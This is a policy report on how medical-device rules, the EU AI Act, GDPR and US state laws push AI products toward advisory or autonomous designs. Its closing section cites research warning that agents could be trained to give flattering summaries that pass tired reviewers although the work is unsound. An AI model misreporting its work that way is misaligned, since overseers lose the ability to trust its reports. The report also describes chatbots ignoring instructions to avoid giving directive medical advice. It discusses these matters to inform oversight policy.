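FDA also distinguishes among advisory products that lose the exemption. In February 2018 it authorized software from Viz.ai that looks for signs of a blocked artery in brain scans and alerts a stroke specialist's phone. The company tested the software on 300 scans and showed that it could alert specialists an average of about 52 minutes sooner than the usual process.

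The decision created a new class of device for software that triages scans. Later developers could use the cheaper 510(k) route by showing that their products were similar to Viz.ai's. The class's design limits allow the software to notify a clinician that a scan may be urgent, but not to mark a location on the original image or remove a scan from the radiologist's queue. The radiologist still reads every scan in the normal way.

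Dozens of triage products followed, from companies including Aidoc and RapidAI. Software that marks suspected disease on a scan belongs to other classes, and its developer often has to run a study showing that doctors read scans better with it. A triage developer can usually rely on tests of the software alone. A company might therefore sell software that locates a suspected bleed but doesn't show the doctor where it is.

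This is strong evidence that certification can change what advisory software does. It is less clear whether hiding the location helps patients. Radiologists may search the scan more thoroughly without a mark to focus their attention on one spot, but they could also miss a small bleed that the software had found.

### Chatbots that were told to stay exempt

A general chatbot can answer almost any medical question, so its developer can't keep it exempt just by choosing its inputs. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) tested whether instructions would work instead. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 that the models were decision-support tools without FDA authorization and should support a health professional's judgment but not give a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, especially in an emergency.

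The researchers then asked for advice on preventive care and on five emergencies, repeating each case five times. Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all 25 responses and Llama-3 did so in 13. Adding 48 examples from FDA's guidance to the instructions did not change these overall rates.

Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. In some of the preventive cases, Llama-3 started to give a device-like answer and then replaced it with an apology, which suggests that developers can also use a separate filter to block answers that instructions don't prevent.

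But perfect compliance wouldn't necessarily be good for patients. The models' advice included calling emergency services, and GPT-4's included naloxone for the opioid overdose, which is what a bystander should give. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate. That seems too generous, because they also list aspirin among Llama-3's recommendations for a stroke and for the overdose. Aspirin can be dangerous if the stroke involves bleeding, and it does nothing for an opioid overdose.

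Chatbot companies mostly avoid device rules in a simpler way, by stating that they don't intend their products to give medical advice. This works because a product's intended use largely determines whether it is a device. However, *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025) found that the share of language models' medical outputs containing disclaimers fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025.

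Martin and Peile (2026), in *AI in Medicine*, argue that OpenAI's ChatGPT Health is an unregulated medical device because its intended use includes diagnosing symptoms. The FDA considers software that advises patients about disease to be a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Its January guidance didn't address health chatbots, so their developers get much of the exemption's benefit without leaving the decision to a clinician.

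### A scale instead of a line

In August 2026, FDA asked for comments on a more graduated approach. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a grid that scores each function of a medical device on its independence and on the harm that a wrong output could cause. The independence score rises from functions that give neutral information, to those that urge a particular action, to those that act under a clinician's supervision, to those that act alone. Developers would need more evidence for functions with higher scores.

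Such a scale could reward a developer for each step back from autonomy, even if its product still counts as a device. But advice doesn't always score low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to the emergency room ranks as high risk. Among actions that software takes alone, prescribing an antibiotic for confirmed strep throat ranks below starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. FDA also plans to judge how directive an output really is, so adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the score, and developers would find it harder to pass the design test by changing only the wording.

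The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports scoring both independence and harm, which is notable because the Chamber represents device makers and AI developers. However, FDA's discussion paper isn't policy, and formal guidance could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the discussion paper doesn't explain how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid fits FDA's three existing risk classes.

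One idea in the paper could reduce the advantage of advisory products. FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterward. If developers of autonomous products face the most testing now, they would benefit most from this change. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get FDA clearance, strongly favors it.

So far, cautious designs have had an easier path. Innolitics reports that in December 2025 FDA cleared a narrow UpDoc function in which a language model handles the conversation, a fixed protocol controls what happens, and a clinician supervises. MedTech Dive has since reported that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, so UpDoc's clearance may not yet have led to sales.

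### A diagnosis without a doctor

The exemption did not discourage the best-known autonomous medical product, IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes. It gives a primary care clinic one of two instructions, to refer the patient to an eye specialist or to test again in 12 months, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs.

In IDx-DR's main trial, published by Michael Abràmoff and colleagues in 2018, staff at ten primary care sites photographed the eyes of 900 people with diabetes. The staff had no experience of eye imaging and received four hours of training. Among the 819 patients with complete results, the software identified 87.2% of those with more than mild eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. Both figures exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. FDA authorized the product in April 2018.

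An advisory version would still have analyzed images, so it too would have needed FDA's permission. The exemption therefore gave the developer no reason to choose an advisory design. That design would also have been much less useful, because primary care doctors generally can't interpret retinal photographs well enough to check the software, and sending each photograph to a specialist would bring back the delay and cost that the product removes.

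The company accepted responsibility for the software's errors and carried malpractice insurance. In 2019 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted a policy that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept this liability. As with Waymo, full liability didn't stop the company from selling an autonomous product with a measured and fairly low error rate. Eyenuk and AEYE Health later won clearance for similar systems.

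### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

A state can also relax the rules that let only professionals do certain things. In January 2026, Utah announced a trial in which software from the start-up Doctronic renews prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. The trial covers about 190 common medicines for chronic conditions and excludes painkillers, ADHD drugs and injections. Patients pay $4 per renewal. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before the software handles that class on its own, and Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers the software.

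Renewals are a sensible place to try autonomy, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and the patient has usually been taking it for some time. If a doctor costs $120 an hour and spends three minutes on each request, review also adds $6, which is more than the patient pays. The initial reviews give Utah some evidence about common errors, but 250 renewals may not include any instance of a dangerous error that happens once in 1,000 renewals.

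The trial also exposes a gap between states, which regulate the practice of medicine, and FDA, which regulates devices. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some legal experts question FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job. If software that prescribes counts as a practitioner rather than a device, a developer could avoid FDA review by making its product more autonomous, which is the opposite of what the exemption encourages.

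### Who pays for the machine

Permission to sell a product doesn't guarantee sales. Sedasys, a machine from Johnson & Johnson, gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination. A doctor and nurse supervised the machine and set the dose, which it reduced or stopped by itself if the patient showed signs of trouble. In a trial of 1,000 patients, those sedated with Sedasys had smaller drops in blood oxygen than those given the usual sedatives.

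FDA rejected the Sedasys machine in 2010, then approved it in 2013 for healthy adults, provided that an anesthesia professional was immediately available. Anesthesiologists had opposed it. Sedasys cost about $150 per procedure, while an anesthesiologist could cost $600 to $2,000. Johnson & Johnson still stopped selling it in 2016 because of poor sales.

The payment rules probably contributed, because they could make Sedasys a bad purchase for a clinic even if it was much cheaper for the health system. Insurers often paid anesthesia professionals separately, but the fee for the procedure already included sedation by the examining doctor's own team. A clinic that bought Sedasys had to cover the cost from that fee, while much of the saving went to the insurer. Keeping an anesthesia professional nearby reduced the saving further.

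Makers of IDx-DR and similar systems avoided part of this problem. The AMA, which maintains the billing codes that US doctors use, introduced one for autonomous retinal analysis in 2021. Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for older people, set a national rate of about $45 the following year. A clinic that spends $35 per patient on the software and staff time would keep $10, but without the code it might lose the $35.

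Even so, uptake was slow. Kevin Wu and colleagues studied US insurance claims from 2018 to mid-2023 and found 15,097 for AI that detects diabetic eye disease, although more than 30 million people in the country have diabetes. They found 67,306 for AI that assesses coronary artery disease, such as HeartFlow's software, which calculates from a scan how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow. This software is advisory because a cardiologist uses the result to decide on treatment. Medicare has paid roughly $1,000 for each HeartFlow analysis. The higher payment may help explain the difference in claims, but HeartFlow also had billing codes three years earlier.

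Medicare payments can outweigh the benefit of the exemption. In 2020, Medicare agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra for each eligible stroke patient treated with the help of Viz.ai's software. Medicare makes this kind of payment only for technologies that FDA has authorized. A developer of exempt software saves the cost of clearance, but hospitals can't receive the payment for using its product, so an advisory developer may have good reason to make its product a regulated device.

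Payments also grow with use, whereas clearance is mostly a fixed cost. In the earlier example, the exemption saved the developer about $1.4 million in testing, fees and lost sales. If Medicare paid $20 more per exam when a clinician reviewed the software's result, and the developer could raise its price enough to collect all of it, the extra payments would exceed that saving after about 71,000 exams. For a widely used product, a payment rule could encourage advisory designs much more strongly than the exemption does. But Medicare would have to check that clinicians had actually reviewed the results.

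## Certification of general AI systems by their degree of autonomy

The FDA exemption makes advisory software cheaper to sell in one profession. The European Union's AI Act covers many more fields, from hiring to border control, but it classifies a system mainly by its intended use, so developers gain little under it by leaving decisions to a person. Other schemes grade systems directly by autonomy, but few make less autonomous systems cheaper.

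### What the EU AI Act exempts

The AI Act lists high-risk uses in eight fields, including hiring, education, credit and policing. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that human involvement doesn't affect whether a system is high-risk, because it doesn't change the system's purpose. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) likewise states that "There is NO human-in-the-loop exemption". Software that only suggests which applicants to interview therefore has all the high-risk duties, while an agent that pays suppliers unattended has none, because paying invoices isn't a listed use.

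Article 6(3) offers a way out. A system with a listed use is exempt if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as finding duplicate files.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
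- It prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

The Commission reads these conditions narrowly. Software can be exempt if it shows a benefits official the relevant legal provisions, but not if it recommends an outcome for the claim. Filing visa documents into fixed folders counts as procedural, but labeling them "useful" or "less useful" doesn't. The FDA exemption covers software whose recommendations a clinician can check, while the European one mostly covers software that makes no recommendation about the case.

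The conditions on completed work favor having the person decide first and the software check afterward. For example, recruiters could assess applicants unaided, and software could then flag decisions that seem inconsistent with earlier ones. Recruiters who have already formed a view are probably less likely to copy the software's. But the employer still pays for all of the recruiters' time, so it would buy this software to improve decisions rather than to cut costs.

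A system that profiles people can't use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that scores the risk of a shipping container doesn't profile anyone, but a tool that checks hiring decisions for consistency would if it evaluated the recruiters' own characteristics. Useful advice about a person nearly always involves evaluating them, so most advisory products for hiring or consumer lending can't be exempt.

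Developers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasons before sale and register the product in an EU database. Authorities can fine those who misclassify a product to avoid the rules. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* describes a proposal to drop the registration requirement, which EU data protection bodies opposed because it would weaken accountability. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, kept registration but shortened the form.

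The Commission's guidelines are a non-binding draft. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026.

### What high-risk status costs

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its training data, keep technical documentation and make the system log its activity. Article 14 also requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, override its output and stop it. The developer also needs a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.

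Before sale, the developer must complete a conformity assessment showing that the product meets these requirements. For most listed uses, the developer does the assessment itself, and only biometric systems may need an outside body. A high-risk hiring tool can therefore reach the market without an independent certificate.

Estimates of the cost of complying with the EU's AI Act vary widely. DataGuidance reports that a study for the Commission put the main duties at about €30,000 a year for an average AI product, or roughly 17% of the investment in it. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021), from the think tank that led the study, says the 17% applies only to companies that don't already meet any of the requirements. A new quality management system would cost another €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year to maintain. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’*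 (2021) says the Commission left this system out of its estimate because it thought most AI companies already had one. More recently, the German AI Association put annual operating costs at €300,000, a figure that The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators* cites in arguing against the Act.

At least one company, Bauer Group, uses the risk classes to decide what to sell. Its *Effort assessment* approves minimal-risk products automatically and reviews high-risk ones case by case. It rules out selling a product in the EU if it needs an outside assessment, or if compliance would cost more than 15% of its contribution margin (revenue minus variable costs) over three years. The company expects a high-risk product to take 268 to 536 hours of compliance work, or less than half that if it already meets the EU's cybersecurity law. The rule supports the view that certification affects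 which products companies sell, but it would steer Bauer Group away from hiring software in general, including software that leaves every decision to a recruiter.

The EU postponed the high-risk duties in 2026, partly because the technical standards that developers would follow were late. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on sale by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A developer with an automatic hiring tool on the market in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties by leaving the design unchanged, but might incur them by redesigning the tool to require a recruiter's approval.

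### A hiring assistant in three versions

Suppose a developer could sell the same model to employers as a note-taker, a ranker or an automatic rejecter.

| | Note-taker | Ranker | Automatic rejecter |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Transcribes interviews and files the answers by question | Scores applicants and gives a recruiter the top ten | Rejects low-scoring applicants without a recruiter |
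| Class under the AI Act | Probably exempt | High-risk | High-risk |
| Developer's duties | Written self-assessment and a short registration | Conformity assessment, quality management, documentation, logs and human oversight | The same, with oversight suited to a more autonomous system |
| Employer's duties | None from the high-risk rules | Assign a competent overseer and tell applicants about the AI | The same |

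The Commission's draft doesn't include a note-taker among its examples, but it exempts software that organizes CVs in a searchable database and software that schedules interviews. A tool that only transcribes interviews seems similar. It would lose the exemption if it rated the answers. It could also lose the exemption if the ranker used its notes, because the Commission treats linked components as one system to stop developers from splitting a product to escape the rules. The Commission also treats agents that coordinate with one another as one system.

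The ranker is high-risk even though a recruiter can override it. One of the Commission's examples is a matching tool whose users "retain discretion" over its recommendations. The Commission classifies the tool as high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision.

The Act therefore makes the note-taker cheaper to sell than the ranker, but makes the ranker barely cheaper to sell than the rejecter. The main difference between the ranker and the rejecter comes from Article 14, which requires oversight to suit a system's autonomy as well as its risks. The rejecter might need extra monitoring tools, but they probably wouldn't cost as much as the wages it saves. EU data protection law separately restricts fully automatic decisions, which gives the ranker an advantage it doesn't get from the AI Act's classes.

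The Act does fairly well on the earlier design test, because a developer can't escape it by adding an approval button. It does poorly on the profit test, because a real approval step saves the developer no more than a token one.

### Aviation's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) grades AI by how it shares work with a person. Level 1 systems assist the person, for example by suggesting a route to a pilot. Level 2 systems work in a team with the person and can carry out some decisions themselves under that person's direction or supervision. Level 3 covers advanced automation, including systems that act without supervision.

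Aviation authorities would apply the levels when they approve equipment. EASA's 2024 guidance sets more objectives for systems with more authority or a more safety-critical function, so a lower level can mean less work for the developer. The guidance covered only the first two levels, so a developer of a level 3 system had nothing comparable to follow. That uncertainty could be a stronger reason to start with an assistant than a higher fee would.

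The AI Act may add to these requirements. Under the 2026 amendments, the EU must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

Grades like these are easier to apply in aviation, where nobody can sell airliner equipment without approval and designers know roughly what pilots will use it for. A general agent can do tasks as different as booking travel and editing a database, so a certifier has much less idea what to test.

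### Certificates for general agents

Feng and colleagues propose certificates for this kind of agent. The five levels of autonomy are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A certificate would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. A government agency, a nonprofit or a company could issue it after private tests. A developer would have to renew the certificate to connect invoice software to a bank account, so it couldn't get the software certified as an adviser and then let it make payments under the same certificate.

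The proposed test measures how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks without a user. If it reaches a passing score, it is level 5. If not, testers add approvals and rejections, then more involved kinds of help, until it passes.

Grading autonomy by how well an agent performs alone could create the wrong incentives if a law rewarded low grades. Suppose an agent pays suppliers without asking but gets one payment in ten wrong. If the passing score were 95%, the agent would fail alone but might pass if a user could reject bad payments. It could then receive a lower autonomy grade than a more accurate agent that also pays without asking. A legal discount should instead depend on which acts an agent can complete without approval.

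The amount of testing required could also favor autonomy. Showing that a system belongs at level 5 takes one round of tests, while working down to level 1 takes five. Feng and colleagues suggest starting at the level the developer expects, which would avoid most of the extra rounds. They don't propose more lenient legal treatment for any level, although they expect certifiers to examine the planning of level 4 and 5 agents more rigorously.

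The levels also don't match the distinction between advisory and autonomous designs. Software that processes invoices overnight and asks a clerk to approve each payment would be level 4, because the user is only an approver. A discount limited to the lowest three levels would exclude it, even though the clerk makes every payment decision.

Competing scales add to the confusion by using the same term differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the scale by Feng and colleagues, which names the user's role, with one by Morris and colleagues, which names the AI's role. On the Morris scale, a level 2 "consultant" is an AI that helps when a person calls on it. On the Feng scale, the level 3 "consultant" is the user, and the agent leads the work. Vendors could advertise either kind of system as consultant-level AI.

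Interface proposes that courts and insurers use its levels without a certifier. The levels are based on how general an agent is, who decides when and how it acts, and what outside systems it can reach. Responsibility would shift from users to developers mainly at levels 4 and 5. Interface expects that a higher standard of care at level 5 could lead developers to favor level 3 or 4 designs that require approval at certain points, such as a user's sign-off on financial transactions.

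But shifting liability from an informed buyer to the developer doesn't necessarily change which design is more profitable, as the airline example showed. Interface's levels would favor advisory designs more reliably if they increased the total that the developer and buyer had to pay. Strict liability could do this, and Interface thinks it may suit level 5. Interface also warns that users who escape liability at level 5 might deploy agents carelessly.

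Companies can also use autonomy levels internally. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* applies the five user roles to agents that companies build for their own use and recommends stricter controls at higher levels. A bank that chose a lower level for an agent could save its risk team some work without any change in the law.

### Agent standards and insurance

The US standards agency NIST began an initiative on AI agent standards in early 2026. Its early work concerned security and how agents identify themselves and prove what they are authorized to do. Such standards could make limits on an agent's authority easier to enforce. For example, a bank could reject a payment from an agent whose credentials allowed it only to prepare drafts. However, the standards don't directly reward advisory designs.

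AIUC-1, the standard that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company ties to its insurance, is closer to a certificate that developers can use commercially. It covers areas including security, safety and reliability but doesn't grade autonomy, so a developer earns no better grade for having its agent ask for approval before each payment. The certificate may increase sales of autonomous agents by reassuring buyers who would otherwise have insisted on human review. That is a good result if the audits find the important faults, but it doesn't steer developers toward advisory designs.

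### Fixed costs and large developers

The main objection to certification, as to registering investment advisers, is that large developers can spread a fixed cost over more customers. Suppose the hiring ranker would earn €480 more per customer each year than the exempt note-taker. If a developer spreads the €260,000 cost of a new quality management system over five years, it pays about €153,000 a year for the system, its maintenance and the other duties, based on the Commission study's figures. The ranker is then more profitable only for developers with more than about 320 customers. For a developer that already has a quality management system, the threshold is only 63 customers.

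Once a developer has paid to sell a high-risk tool for ranking job applicants, it can add automatic rejection without moving into a more expensive class. If employers would pay €10 a month more for that feature, the Act's fixed costs would give the developer little reason not to offer it. A small developer may avoid the high-risk class, while a large one gets certified and then offers whatever degree of autonomy its customers want.

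Slides published by the Council of the European Union describe compliance as very costly for small businesses with limited legal resources. The European Union's 2026 amendments simplify documentation for smaller companies and let them scale quality management to their size. This should help them compete, but it also weakens whatever incentive they had to stay exempt.

Supporters of certification can reply that its costs could rise with autonomy, as in Aguirre's tiers, if more autonomous systems had to pass stricter tests. Suppose a regulator accepted one wrong rejection in 100 from a tool whose output a recruiter reviews, but only one in 1,000 from a tool that acts alone. To show this with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 test cases without an error for the reviewed tool and about 3,000 for the unattended one. If an expert charged €20 to judge each case, the tests would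 cost €6,000 and €60,000. The extra €54,000 would matter to a developer with 100 customers, at €540 per customer, but would be only about €11 per customer for a developer with 5,000.

A cost that grows with use would affect large developers as well. The regulator could require an independent recruiter to recheck one in 50 automatic rejections for as long as the product was in use. If each recheck cost €5, that would add 10 cents per rejection however many customers the developer had. But an employer that would otherwise have paid a recruiter €5 to review each rejection would still save €4.90 per rejection. Audits alone can't make full human review the cheaper design unless they cover nearly every rejection.

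They could still make limited review attractive. For the 10 cents per rejection that the random audit costs, the employer's own recruiter could review the 2% of applicants closest to the cutoff before the software rejected them. If the regulator waived the audit for products that worked this way, developers would have a reason to build in human decisions where the software was least certain.

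## Laws that reserve the final decision for a person, and whether the person decides

The EU's AI Act treats a hiring tool that ranks applicants almost the same as one that rejects them, but EU data protection law distinguishes between the two. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, so a company can avoid the restriction by leaving the decision to a person. Some US states go further and forbid machines from making certain decisions. These laws favor advisory products more directly than liability or certification does, but many barely define what the person has to do.

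### Decisions made "solely" by machine

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as an automatic refusal of credit. A company can still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorizes it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it has to let the person have a human intervene, give their side and contest the decision.

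The cheapest way to avoid Article 22 is to employ someone who approves whatever the software proposes. Uber, for example, deactivated drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted that Uber's risk team had made the decisions, but in 2023 the appeal court found that the team's role was little more than symbolic. Judges can therefore examine whether a reviewer actually made the decision, but only if somebody sues and can find out what the reviewer did.

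One company can also calculate a score that another uses to make the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders scores that predict whether a person will repay a loan. After a lender turned a woman down, she asked SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only a broad outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that its customers made the decisions. Lenders generally can't explain the scores either, because they don't calculate them.

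In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the score plays a "determining role" in whether a bank lends. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a loan. The CJEU reasoned that treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would let companies avoid Article 22 of the GDPR.

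The ruling matters to AI developers because it puts legal duties on the company that supplies the advice, even though another company acts on it. But as Verfassungsblog (2023) points out, the ruling depends on a factual finding about how heavily banks rely on the score. The same score could count as a decision at a bank that rejects nearly everyone below a threshold, and as advice at a bank that also weighs income and savings. SCHUFA can't easily tell which kind of bank it is selling to. Improving a score may also cause it to lose its advisory status, since customers tend to rely more on a score that is usually right.

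### Less reason to add a reviewer

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change. The package's AI provisions moved faster, with a provisional deal reached by May 2026, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026).

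The UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the country's version of Article 22 with looser rules, which took effect on February 5, 2026. They generally allow significant automated decisions if the company tells people about the decisions and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

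The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, so adding a token reviewer is less likely to take a decision out of that category. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, says in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), that the reviewer should understand the system's limits, consider the relevant facts and have the authority to change the outcome before it affects anyone. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough.

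The two changes give employers a reason to choose automation openly. Suppose an employer receives 10,000 applications, and a recruiter who costs £20 an hour needs three minutes to consider each one properly. Meaningful involvement then costs £10,000. If software decides instead, and 200 applicants ask for a human review that takes half an hour, the reviews cost £2,000. *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2026) predicts that many employers will make this choice, because reviewing every candidate is often impractical at high volumes.

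The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* found that many employers using automated recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions. Most of them had thought they were using decision support, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Regulators should therefore be wary of relying on companies to report whether a person is involved. The ICO's draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), cites a survey in which 84% of organizations using AI said they checked its output and only 2% reported no oversight. Those answers cover all uses of AI, and an employer that only glances at a shortlist could honestly say it had checked.

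### Eighteen audits in New York

On paper, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers advisory tools as well as autonomous ones, because it applies to software that substantially assists or replaces an employer's discretion in hiring or promotion. An employer using such a tool must pay for a yearly independent audit that compares results by race and sex, publish a summary of the audit, and notify candidates. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

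The city's rules then narrowed the definition. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose an employer bases its final choice 40% on a tool's score, 30% on an interview and 30% on a work sample. The tool needs an audit. If the employer changes those weights to 33%, 34% and 33%, the tool no longer needs one, though the software is the same and many of the same people will get the jobs.

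For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, a few months after enforcement began. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of these, 14 audit reports and 12 notices came from the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city.

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, since some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the definition. The study calls this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. Some employers assured candidates on their websites that they didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough for an exemption.

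Publishing an audit can also be riskier than withholding it. The law sets no limit on how unequal the results may be, but a bad result could help a rejected candidate sue for discrimination. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. By early November 2024, Gerchick et al. (2025) had found 44 public audit reports.

Enforcement did little to change the calculation. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the city agency responsible reviewed 32 companies' published audits and identified one problem. When the state comptroller audited the agency, the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three quarters of their test calls to the city's hotline about these tools never reached the agency. The agency has since agreed to most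 of the recommended improvements.

The law did change some behavior. One employer told the *Null Compliance* researchers it had stopped using the tools for New York jobs. A lawyer quoted in Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) said others had stopped using AI in hiring. But these employers dropped the tools rather than switching to more advisory ones, and there is little sign that vendors redesigned their products to leave more of the decision to recruiters. Vendors had little reason to, because the exemption depends on how each employer uses the software.

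### Denials and therapy

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, gives health insurers much less room to declare themselves exempt. It allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Texas passed a stricter rule in 2025 that bars automated systems from making such denials, even partly. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and use independent judgment.

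These laws restrict denials but let software approve care by itself, so an insurer can build a system that approves requests autonomously but only advises a person on denials. Requiring a person to decide denials is sensible, because a wrong denial can harm a patient while a wrong approval usually just costs the insurer money. In 2025 major US insurers pledged to answer at least 80% of electronic requests for approval in real time by 2027, and to keep medical professionals reviewing clinical denials. These laws favor that design, although the insurers were also responding to federal pressure and public anger about delays.

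Requiring a doctor to make the final decision can still add almost nothing to an insurer's costs. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A computer flagged claims that didn't match a list of accepted treatments, and the doctors signed off on the rejections in batches. Cigna said the system was meant to speed up payment of routine claims and didn't deny anyone care, since patients had already been treated.

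If a doctor costs $150 an hour, a 1.2-second review costs 5 cents and a five-minute review costs $12.50. A law that allows 1.2-second reviews barely affects an insurer's choice of design, while one that requires five-minute reviews gives the insurer a good reason to mark fewer claims for denial. California's law requires the decision to reflect the patient's own medical history, which should rule out signing denials in batches, but it sets no minimum review time.

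An Illinois law from August 2025 lets licensed therapists use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but bars AI from making therapeutic decisions independently or conducting therapy with a client. A therapist must review any treatment plan that AI drafts. Fines reach $10,000 per violation. Nevada passed a similar law that year.

Here there is direct evidence that products changed. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, a therapy chatbot, had stopped serving users in Illinois and was urging them to complain to their legislators. Another app, Earkick, had changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Neither company put a therapist in charge. A therapist's time costs far more than an app subscription, so an advisory version would have been a different business. General chatbots stayed available because their makers don't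 sell them as therapy, and some people who lost access to Ash probably turned to them.

### What reviewers miss

Even a conscientious reviewer may add little. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists classified mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82% to about 45%, so expertise reduced automation bias but did not eliminate it.

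As software improves, its remaining errors can become harder to catch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had people search cluttered images, similar to airport X-rays, for a target object. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. If catch rates fall as the software improves, the case for reviewing everything weakens even faster than in the airline example, where employees catch half the errors however rare they become.

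AI agents make human review harder. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that an agent's user must pursue their own goal while judging a long stream of plans, tool calls and results that arrive faster than anyone can read them. People take shortcuts as a result. In one study the paper cites, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

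Repeated requests for approval make this worse, as the testers' falling refusal rate in Anthropic's experiment suggests. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers may then train agents on the approvals. If tired users approve confident, easily skimmed summaries, training could reward the agent for writing them even when the work behind them is unsound. They present this as a risk and don't show that it has happened, but it could happen without anyone intending to deceive.

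Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them. A 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centers that had introduced AI to help spot polyps. In examinations without the AI, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The study wasn't randomized, so differences in patients or workload could explain some of the drop. But the result fits the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves operators with the rarest and hardest problems while taking away the practice they need to solve them.

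Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a plan. The distinction is reasonable, but it favors some advisory designs over others. A clerk who reviews one proposed payment is more like a search engine user than like someone supervising 40 steps in real time.

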